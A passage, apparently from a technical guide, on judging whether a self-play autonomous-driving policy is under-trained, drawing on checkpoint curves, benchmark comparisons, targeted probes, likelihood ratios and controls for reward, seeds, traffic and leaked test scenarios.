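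Results on the larger Val14 suite suggest that the difference in time to collision on interPlan reflected real danger. On Val14's 1,118 scenarios, the self-play policy scored 62.5 for time to collision and PDM scored 93.8, a gap similar to the one on interPlan. The collision scores on Val14 also differed, at 91.5 for the self-play policy and 97.9 for PDM. The two suites contain different scenarios, so this doesn't prove that the policy is more dangerous on interPlan, but a tester with only the interPlan results would have been right to investigate.

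The comfort score is harder to interpret. The self-play policy's reward depended only on collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, so nothing in training discouraged jerky driving. One would expect a low comfort score from that reward, however long the training lasted.

### Progress at successive checkpoints

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) compares early and late policies more directly, testing checkpoints from Gigaflow's training on a road where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars starting on the right got past the obstruction. Cars from the leftmost lane still usually failed after 5 billion steps and succeeded unreliably after 10 billion. After 100 billion, every car got through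 without incident.

A tester who counted only collisions could therefore mistake the billion-step checkpoint for a competent one. Comparing the share of cars that get past the obstruction from each starting lane shows what the policy still has to learn. Each checkpoint drove among copies of itself, so some of the improvement may come from the other cars driving better.

The finished policy had trained for a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It scored 93.8 on Val14 without any training on the tests' own recordings, while the best earlier result in the comparison was 92.2. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 15 of its collisions there and attributed nine to sensor noise or invalid starting positions, four to pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and two to other cars running red lights. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings,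 the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Its collision rate of 0.43% is therefore close to the lowest that any policy could achieve in that test.

### The Tartu study

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, researchers at the University of Tartu tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, hoping eventually to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city. Their better policy, a Transformer, had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and trained on 57 simulated years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's. Maps and rewards also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

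The researchers ran both on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, using Gigaflow's published results. Infractions are per kilometre:

| | Leaderboard, Transformer | Leaderboard, Gigaflow | LAV, Transformer | LAV, Gigaflow | Longest6, Transformer | Longest6, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 29 | 93 | 17 | 99 | 23 | 92 |
| Route completed | 84% | 97% | 80% | 99% | 67% | 99% |
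| Hit a vehicle | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Hit a pedestrian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ran a red light | 2.20 | 0.01 | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.82 | 0.04 |
| Ran a stop sign | 0.73 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Left the route | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The collision rates are broadly similar, but the driving scores differ by 64 to 82 points. Most of that gap comes from running red lights and stop signs and from not finishing routes. The Transformer turned the wrong way in 45% of scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to its next waypoint. It got stuck in 17% of scenarios, either facing an oncoming car while overtaking or halfway round a tight turn.

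Many of the rule violations were harmless. About 84% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected came from a mismatch between CARLA's rule and the one used in training. In the other 16%, the policy drove around the red stop line through the oncoming lane, which its training did not penalise. The researchers also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of these, the car had no other vehicle to consider, in 24% it gave way before or after the sign rather than at it, and 14% were dangerous.

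The difference remains when only the worrying violations are counted. On the leaderboard routes, 16% of the 2.20 red-light violations per kilometre would be worrying, or about 0.35 per kilometre, still far above Gigaflow's 0.01. The same calculation for stop signs gives 0.10, compared with zero for Gigaflow. Both estimates assume that the inspected violations are typical of those routes.

The similar collision rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because the Transformer hit only 15 vehicles across all three sets of routes. A policy with an expected total of 8 to 25 could plausibly have produced that count by chance. In Waymax, the Transformer's collision rate was 2.20%, about five times Gigaflow's. CARLA's collision counts were too small, or its routes too different, to reveal this weakness.

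A tester could also have measured the car's distance to the road edge, which might have given early warning of about a third of the 56 Waymax failures that the researchers inspected. In 18% of them, the car drove too close to the edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car turned away from the edge too sharply and hit it with its rear end.

### Probes that change one thing

A rule violation doesn't show which features of the scene a policy was responding to. The Tartu researchers studied this using probes, small sets of scenarios designed to test one suspected weakness. They created 63 scenarios in which two cars approach a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The cars would collide if both kept a constant speed. The policy controlled both cars, and no run ended in a collision. But in 59% of the runs, the car on the main road gave way to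 the one that should have waited.

The researchers then ran the same 63 scenarios with the stop lines removed from the policy's observations. Who gave way changed in only one scenario, where the car behind the line gave way only when the line was hidden. This provides no evidence that the policy used the stop lines. The 95% confidence interval for how often the line matters in such scenarios reaches about 8.5%, so a small effect remains possible.

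The absence of collisions is even less reassuring. By the exact bound given earlier, 63 clean runs are compatible with a crash rate of up to 4.6%. Both cars also ran the same policy, which may have learned to settle who goes first by speed and distance, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

A second probe used 64 scenarios at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the policy stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, the policy stopped in 14%, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The researchers count stopping and passing behind as giving way, for a total of 85%. The policy was not rewarded for how it treated waiting pedestrians, and an average crash rate would not show that it usually does not stop for them.

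To compare two checkpoints, a tester can run both through such a probe with and without the stop line. If hiding the line changes the late checkpoint's behaviour in many scenarios and the early one's in hardly any, the late one has learned to use the line and the early one ignores it. The tester should also rerun the unaltered scenarios with new seeds to measure how much behaviour varies by chance.

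### Driving style or danger

These measures may record driving style rather than danger. Benchmarks also define good driving differently. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it but does penalise hard braking. A policy could therefore improve its nuPlan score by running a red light instead of braking hard to stop.

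Distelzweig and colleagues provide a partial test of the objection. One policy drives their aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, and they could alter its style by changing the reward weights, without retraining it. The normal style caused a collision in 3.7% of BehaviorBench's 1,000 interactive scenes. Setting the weight on comfort to zero clearly made the driving jerkier, raising comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per episode. There was little sign of extra danger, as collisions rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Switching off the penalty for a short time to collision raised collisions by 1.1 points, though that increase could be chance in a test of this size.

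Comfort can even be worse under a more careful policy. The cautious style had markedly more comfort violations than the normal one, although the two caused collisions at similarly low rates. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that the cautious style's low speed limit and wide following gap made it adjust its speed constantly. A tester who took hard braking as a sign of under-training could mistake a careful late checkpoint for a poor early one.

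The objection is therefore strong for comfort and weaker for time to collision, and for rule violations its strength depends on the details. A difference in style still shows that two policies differ, but not that one of them is more likely to crash.

### Checking that a measure predicts crashes

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, tested several measures on recordings of human drivers. They replayed each recording and issued a warning the first time the measure being tested crossed a threshold. Their first dataset, from the 100-Car study, had 180 sequences leading to a crash or near-crash and 129 safe ones.

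When the threshold for two-dimensional time to collision was set to catch 90% of the dangerous sequences, 65% of the warnings were correct, little better than the 58% that warning every time would have achieved. At a threshold that caught 80% of the sequences, 99% of the warnings were correct. The measure did much worse on crashes from a second study, SHRP2, where apparently no threshold caught even 80% of them. A measure that works on one set of roads and drivers may therefore fail on another.

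Li and colleagues also tested a score for how unusual the gap between two vehicles is in the circumstances. They point out that unusual driving isn't always dangerous and common behaviour sometimes is. Still, of the ready-made measures, this score held up best on the second dataset, where 94% of its warnings were right at a threshold that caught 90% of crashes. A score they trained on crash recordings was equally accurate but gave earlier warnings. For all these measures, a far smaller share of warnings would be right in ordinary traffic, where dangerous sequences are rare.

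There is also evidence that near misses identify dangerous places. *PRISA* (2026) cites studies in which conflicts in simulated traffic correlated with recorded crashes at junctions with traffic lights. But a measure that ranks junctions correctly may not rank two policies correctly at the same junction. For example, one policy may have as many near misses as another but recover from more of them.

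A tester with a simulator can check this directly:

1. Take about ten checkpoints from a different training run, including some that crash often enough to measure.
2. Run them on half the scenarios in a class and calculate each one's near-miss rate, leaving out the episodes that ended in a crash. Every crash passes through a time to collision of zero, so including them would create a correlation automatically.
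3. Run them on the other half and calculate each one's crash rate.
4. Check whether the checkpoints with more near misses also crash more.

As when checking a suite, the checkpoints should include late ones with similar crash rates.

Extreme value theory goes further and estimates a crash rate from the near misses themselves. As Salah and colleagues describe it, the analyst fits a curve to the most extreme values of a measure and extends it to the point of collision. In the simplest version, with m as the typical lowest time to collision in an episode and s as its spread, the estimated crash probability is

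1 − exp(−exp(−m/s))

If m is 3 seconds and s is 0.6, the estimate is 0.67%. If s is 0.5 instead, the estimate falls to 0.25%, so a small error in the spread changes the result nearly threefold.

The method also assumes that crashes are near misses that went slightly further. A policy that doesn't react to pedestrians may keep wide margins in nearly every episode and then hit the first pedestrian who steps out. Before relying on the method in a class with no crashes, the tester should compare its estimates with counted crashes in classes that have enough of them, as there would be after 430 dense merges.

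## Deciding whether lack of training is the cause

Even if a difference between two failure profiles persists in new scenarios, the amount of training may not be the cause. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* compares two versions of DrivoR, a network that drives from camera images. One version learned by copying human drivers, the other by self-play with guidance from a teacher policy. In the HUGSIM simulator, they completed almost the same share of their routes on average, 49.8% and 50.1%. But the self-play version did better on routes of medium difficulty (60.7%, compared with 50.5%) and worse on the most extreme ones (35.4%, compared with 47.1%). The versions differed in how they were trained, but a tester who saw only these figures could mistake the self-play version for an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the extreme routes.

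### Rival causes and their controls

Six other causes can produce a profile that looks like under-training:

| Cause | How it can resemble under-training | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A policy drives jerkily or hesitates because its reward never discouraged it | Use the same reward in training and the same driving-style settings in the test |
| Training scenarios | A policy is weak at merges because it trained on very few | Train both policies on the same scenarios, at the same frequencies |
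| Architecture | A network is too small, or has no memory of what it saw a moment ago | Use the same network design and size |
| Random seed | One unlucky run keeps a weakness that other runs lose | Train at least three policies for each length of training, changing only the seed |
| Traffic model | A policy crashes only among cars that drive differently from those it trained with | Use the same traffic in training, and at least two traffic models in the test |
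| Simulator faults | A software update changes how the simulator detects collisions | Use one version of the simulator, and rerun an old checkpoint to check that its results have not changed |

Two checkpoints from one run share a reward, a set of scenarios, an architecture and a seed, so comparing them rules out most of these causes. Comparisons between projects, such as the Tartu policy and Gigaflow, can rarely do this.

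The random seed alone can change a policy's score substantially. Distelzweig and colleagues trained three self-play policies with different seeds. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes with replayed traffic, the policies averaged 37.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If that standard deviation is typical, two single runs could differ by almost 9 points by chance, so a gap of that size between one short run and one long run would be weak evidence that training length caused it.

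The traffic a policy trains with can determine which test traffic it crashes in more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, policies that trained only against recorded traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of test episodes with recorded traffic and in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. A self-play policy with 30 minutes of human data showed the opposite pattern, causing collisions in 0.7% of episodes with recorded traffic and having collisions of any kind in 0.2% of episodes among its own copies.

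The traffic in the test can also hide the effect of a change in training. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy that normally trains among replayed and rule-based cars. Adding self-play, in which the policy also controls some of the surrounding cars, brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark. The researchers attribute this to nuPlan's rule-based traffic, which doesn't reward more natural interaction. They use the self-play version for driving on real roads.

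### One network with two driving styles

Two policies can behave differently even if their training was identical. For example, the normal and cautious driving styles that Distelzweig and colleagues compared come from one network with different settings. Each car drew new reward settings at the start of every training episode, so the network learned a range of styles.

The normal style loses points above 20 metres per second or when the time to collision falls below 3 seconds. For the cautious style, the limits are 10 metres per second and 8 seconds. The two styles differ in comfort but have similarly low collision rates. When each style controlled every car in the interactive scenes, the cautious cars averaged 14.1 metres from the human driver's position at the same moment, compared with 6.0 metres for the normal cars. One cautious car waited at the entrance to a junction for the whole episode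 while the crossing traffic passed.

Gigaflow's normal and cautious driving styles share the same parameters and the same 100 billion steps of training. A car that never enters the junction may therefore be set to drive cautiously, even though it looks much like the early checkpoints that could not get past an obstruction. Before looking for a cause in training, a tester should check whether each policy accepts driving-style settings and, if so, give both policies the same ones.

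### Testing a series of checkpoints

The main way to test for under-training is to measure how each kind of failure changes during a training run:

1. Save about eight checkpoints from one run, each with roughly twice as much training as the one before.
2. Continue the run well past the point where the later of the two policies stopped. Otherwise it is impossible to see whether the failures had stopped falling.
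3. Run every checkpoint on the same scenario suite with the same traffic, including at least one traffic model that the policy did not train with.
4. For each scenario class, plot the crash probability against the number of training steps, with confidence intervals.
5. Run the unknown policy on the same suite and find the checkpoints that match it in every class.
6. Repeat the series with two more random seeds.

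If the curve for dense merges is still falling at the point where a policy stopped training, that policy is under-trained for merges. If the curve is flat after that point, more of the same training would not have helped. Showing that a curve is flat requires an equivalence test between the later checkpoints. The curves may also be bumpy. In the experiment with 50 humanoid checkpoints, later ones were not always more reliable, and some disagreement between neighbouring checkpoints is only test noise.

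A change in behaviour alone does not show that a policy was still improving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the success rate of a policy trained without human data levelled off, but its choice of actions moved further from that of human drivers throughout training. An early and a late checkpoint from the flat part of the success curve would drive differently, but neither would be under-trained, judged by success rate.

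The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, complicates the comparison. In the same study, it falls steadily towards zero over 20 billion steps, so a checkpoint saved at 8 billion steps was still training at 60% of the initial rate. A run planned to last only 8 billion steps would have finished with very small updates, and its policy might drive better for that reason. If the unknown policy came from a short run that finished as planned, the tester should compare it with other complete short runs rather than with checkpoints from the middle of a long one.

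A tester who has the unknown policy's parameters and training program can also resume its training. If lack of training is the cause, the policy's crash rate with pedestrians should fall towards that of the well-trained policy. The well-trained policy should get the same extra training as a control, because a fall in both crash rates would suggest that something else had changed, such as the learning rate.

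### Placing an unknown policy

Suppose a tester has a policy of unknown origin and knows that it is one of the two in the worked example. It crashes in 7 of 20 pedestrian scenarios. The under-trained policy, with a crash probability of 40%, would crash in 8 on average, and the well-trained one, at 4%, in fewer than one. The likelihood ratio states how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other:

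(0.40 / 0.04)⁷ × (0.60 / 0.96)¹³ ≈ 22,000

Each crash multiplies the ratio by 10, and each episode without a crash multiplies it by 0.625. With four crashes, the ratio would be only about 5 to 1 in favour of the under-trained policy, and with three it would be 3 to 1 in favour of the well-trained one.

The probability that the policy is under-trained depends on both the ratio and what the tester knew beforehand. If the odds were 100 to 1 against the policy being under-trained before the test, they are about 220 to 1 in favour afterwards.

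The calculation assumes that the 20 outcomes are independent, so 20 runs from nearly the same starting position would be weaker evidence. It also assumes that the tester knows both crash probabilities exactly. If the 4% came from one crash in 25 scenarios, the 95% interval for the true value would reach 20%, where the ratio would be only 3 to 1.

The strongest assumption is that the policy must be either the under-trained one or the well-trained one. A third policy that crashes in 35% of pedestrian scenarios because of a badly chosen reward would explain the result slightly better than the under-trained policy does. The 22,000 to 1 ratio rules out the well-trained policy, but it doesn't show that lack of training is the cause.

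A series of checkpoints provides more candidates. Suppose the under-trained policy stopped after 40% of the training, and other checkpoints from the run had these crash probabilities:

| Training completed | Dense merges | Pedestrian steps out | 7 crashes in 20: how many times less likely than at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 70% | 160 |
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 1 |
| 60% | 8% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 6% | 10% | 84 |
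| 100% | 5% | 4% | 22,000 |

The result hardly distinguishes the 40% checkpoint from the 60% one. Adding 430 merges with 43 crashes would raise the ratio between them only to about 4 to 1. The tester may not need to tell them apart, though, because crash rates were still falling at both checkpoints.

Comparing several classes also helps detect other causes. If lack of training explains the unknown policy's weaknesses, they should all match roughly the same stage of the run. Suppose the policy crashes in 7 of 20 pedestrian scenarios but only 22 of 430 merges. The pedestrian result fits the 40% and 60% checkpoints, while the merge result fits the last two. Even the 60% checkpoint would crash in 22 or fewer merges less than 2% of the time. Because the two results match different stages, the policy probably has a different problem, such as too few pedestrians in its training scenarios.

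### Weaknesses that more training does not remove

Distelzweig and colleagues measured checkpoint curves of this kind over 100 billion agent steps, counting each decision by each car as one step. They trained one policy with the simple reward described earlier and another with a complex reward that added comfort and lane-keeping. They tested checkpoints from both runs on BehaviorBench's 1,000 interactive scenes.

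With the simple reward, every checkpoint caused almost no collisions when self-play policies of the same kind controlled the traffic. With rule-based traffic, the same checkpoints caused about ten times as many collisions, and the rate did not fall steadily with more training. The complex reward produced the same pattern with a larger gap.

A tester who used only the familiar traffic could not have told the checkpoints apart. A checkpoint with a 0.5% collision rate causes about five collisions in 1,000 scenes, and distinguishing that rate from 0.25% would take more than 9,000 scenes per checkpoint. The rule-based traffic exposed a weakness, but more of the same training did not reduce it, so it does not fit the definition of under-training. Distelzweig and colleagues point to Gigaflow's varied driving styles as one remedy, though Gigaflow also used far more training.

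*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that performance rose in proportion to the amount of self-play training. That study trained camera-based networks to copy a teacher policy, so its curves may level off at a different point from those of other training processes. A tester therefore has to measure the curve for the training process that produced the policy being tested.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, tested directly whether more training would fix a policy's remaining failures. They started with a self-play policy that had trained for 100 billion steps and gave it another billion in several different ways. One version simply continued self-play. Another, CounterPlay, targeted the failures:

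1. When a car fails, the program returns to an earlier moment in the episode and tries again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive.
2. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other car has a new or earlier accident as a result.
3. It repeats the successful retry with new random numbers, to check that the success was not luck.
4. It trains the policy to copy the successful driving under its normal settings.

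These are the results on the interactive scenes, averaged over eight kinds of traffic:

| | Original policy | Continued self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 58.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 |
| At-fault collisions | 3.75% | 2.17% | 2.57% |
| Original timeouts that became successes | – | 4.9% | 45.9% |

Continued self-play reduced at-fault collisions by about two fifths, slightly more than CounterPlay did. It barely changed the composite score, while CounterPlay raised it by 8 points. Reducing collisions had little effect on the score because the original policy's main failure was running out of time, which happened in 23.1% of episodes. The original policy therefore seems to have been under-trained for avoiding collisions, although the small learning rate in the extra training may also have contributed.

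Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the timeouts. Wei and colleagues also ran a version of CounterPlay that retried the failed tasks without changing the driving style, and it scored only 59.8. Switching the original policy from its normal to its aggressive setting raised its score to 69.9 without further training, while at-fault collisions rose from 3.75% to 4.38%. The network could already complete many of these tasks, but it waited too long under its normal setting. But a billion steps is only 1% of the original training, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a much longer run would have reduced the timeouts.

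### How training scenarios change the remaining failures

A policy that has trained for a long time on too few scenarios can look like one that stopped early. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, every self-play policy trained for 20 billion steps, but the number of maps varied. These are the rates of at-fault collisions on the 200 most interactive scenes for the policies trained without human data:

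| Training maps | Recorded traffic | Rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 3.8% |

The 100-map policy could be mistaken for an early checkpoint of the 10,000-map policy based on crash rate alone, although both trained for the same number of steps. Training on more maps greatly reduced collisions with rule-based traffic, but training for more steps had not done so in BehaviorBench's checkpoint curves. The slight rise at 50,000 maps may be chance, especially as the paper lists only one training seed.

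*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of variety from the amount of training by keeping the number of simulation steps constant and varying the number of training scenarios on simulated highways. As the number of scenarios grew, the share that the policy passed soon levelled off, but its safety measures kept improving. The kind of variety mattered too. With the same number of scenarios, a policy trained on varied roads collided in 7.0% of tests, while one trained on varied behaviour by other drivers collided in 2.2%.

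More recent evidence shows that the choice of training scenarios can change one kind of failure and barely affect another. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 300,000 steps on scenarios from the same 400 Waymo recordings. One method replayed the recordings. Another also used altered versions of them and changed the emphasis in six stages, for example from dense traffic to difficult road layouts. On 83 test scenarios from nuScenes, a separate dataset, the replay and staged policies had almost the same collision rate, 22.2% and 21.9%. But the replay policies left the road in 9.4% of episodes, compared with 5.3% for the staged policies.

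These rates are averages over five random seeds, and the off-road difference is larger than the variation between seeds would explain. But it amounts to only three or four of the 83 scenarios, so it may not hold on other roads. The pattern differed on 100 Waymo test scenarios, where the staged policies also had fewer collisions (13.2%, compared with 18.2%).

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues came close to comparing lack of training with a poor choice of scenarios. They trained one policy for up to 300,000 steps on randomly chosen scenarios. They trained the other on scenarios selected by their search, but restarted from the initial policy every 25,000 steps, so it never had more than a twelfth as much training. Both policies collided in 25.3% of the nuScenes test episodes. The policy with less training left the road more often, in 22.9% of episodes compared with 15.7%, but that difference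 could be chance because there was only a single run of each and so few scenarios. A tester could not tell from the nuScenes results which policy lacked training.

A tester can separate the two causes by training two copies of the same checkpoint further, by the same amount, one on the original mix of scenarios and the other on a mix with more of the situations where the policy fails. If both copies improve equally, the policy needed more training. If only the copy trained on the new mix improves, the original mix was the main problem.

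### Suites that have leaked into training

Suppose the unknown policy from the worked example had practised the 20 pedestrian scenarios during training and crashed in none of them. The likelihood ratio would favour the well-trained policy by about 12,000 to 1, even if the unknown policy hit 40% of pedestrians elsewhere.

Leakage also distorts comparisons between checkpoints, because crash rates on the leaked scenarios can keep falling after the policy has stopped improving in new situations. An earlier checkpoint would then look under-trained even though more training would not help on the road.

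Zhang and colleagues generated a test set in which every pair of parameter values, such as a particular speed and a particular gap, occurred at least once. They then excluded the test scenarios when they drew scenarios for training.

With recorded scenes, a tester can compare the identification numbers of the training and test scenarios. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* does this for its imitation-learning models. The comparison can miss altered copies of a recording, which may have a new number but the same road and nearly the same traffic. Ye and colleagues, for example, produced more than 2,000 variants of their 400 recordings. The tester should therefore check which recording each scenario came from.

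Information can also leak through the choice of a training method. Ye and colleagues used 50 nuScenes scenarios to choose which training mixes to keep and a separate 83 for the final test. The search still favoured mixes that suited nuScenes, so the researchers do not present the result as a test on unfamiliar data.

If the training records are missing, the tester can build new pedestrian scenarios of the same kind and run every checkpoint on both sets. The earliest checkpoints should crash about equally often on both, which would show that the sets are equally hard. If later checkpoints crash much less often on the old set than on the new one, the old scenarios have probably leaked into training, and the tester should use only the new set to judge whether training stopped too soon.
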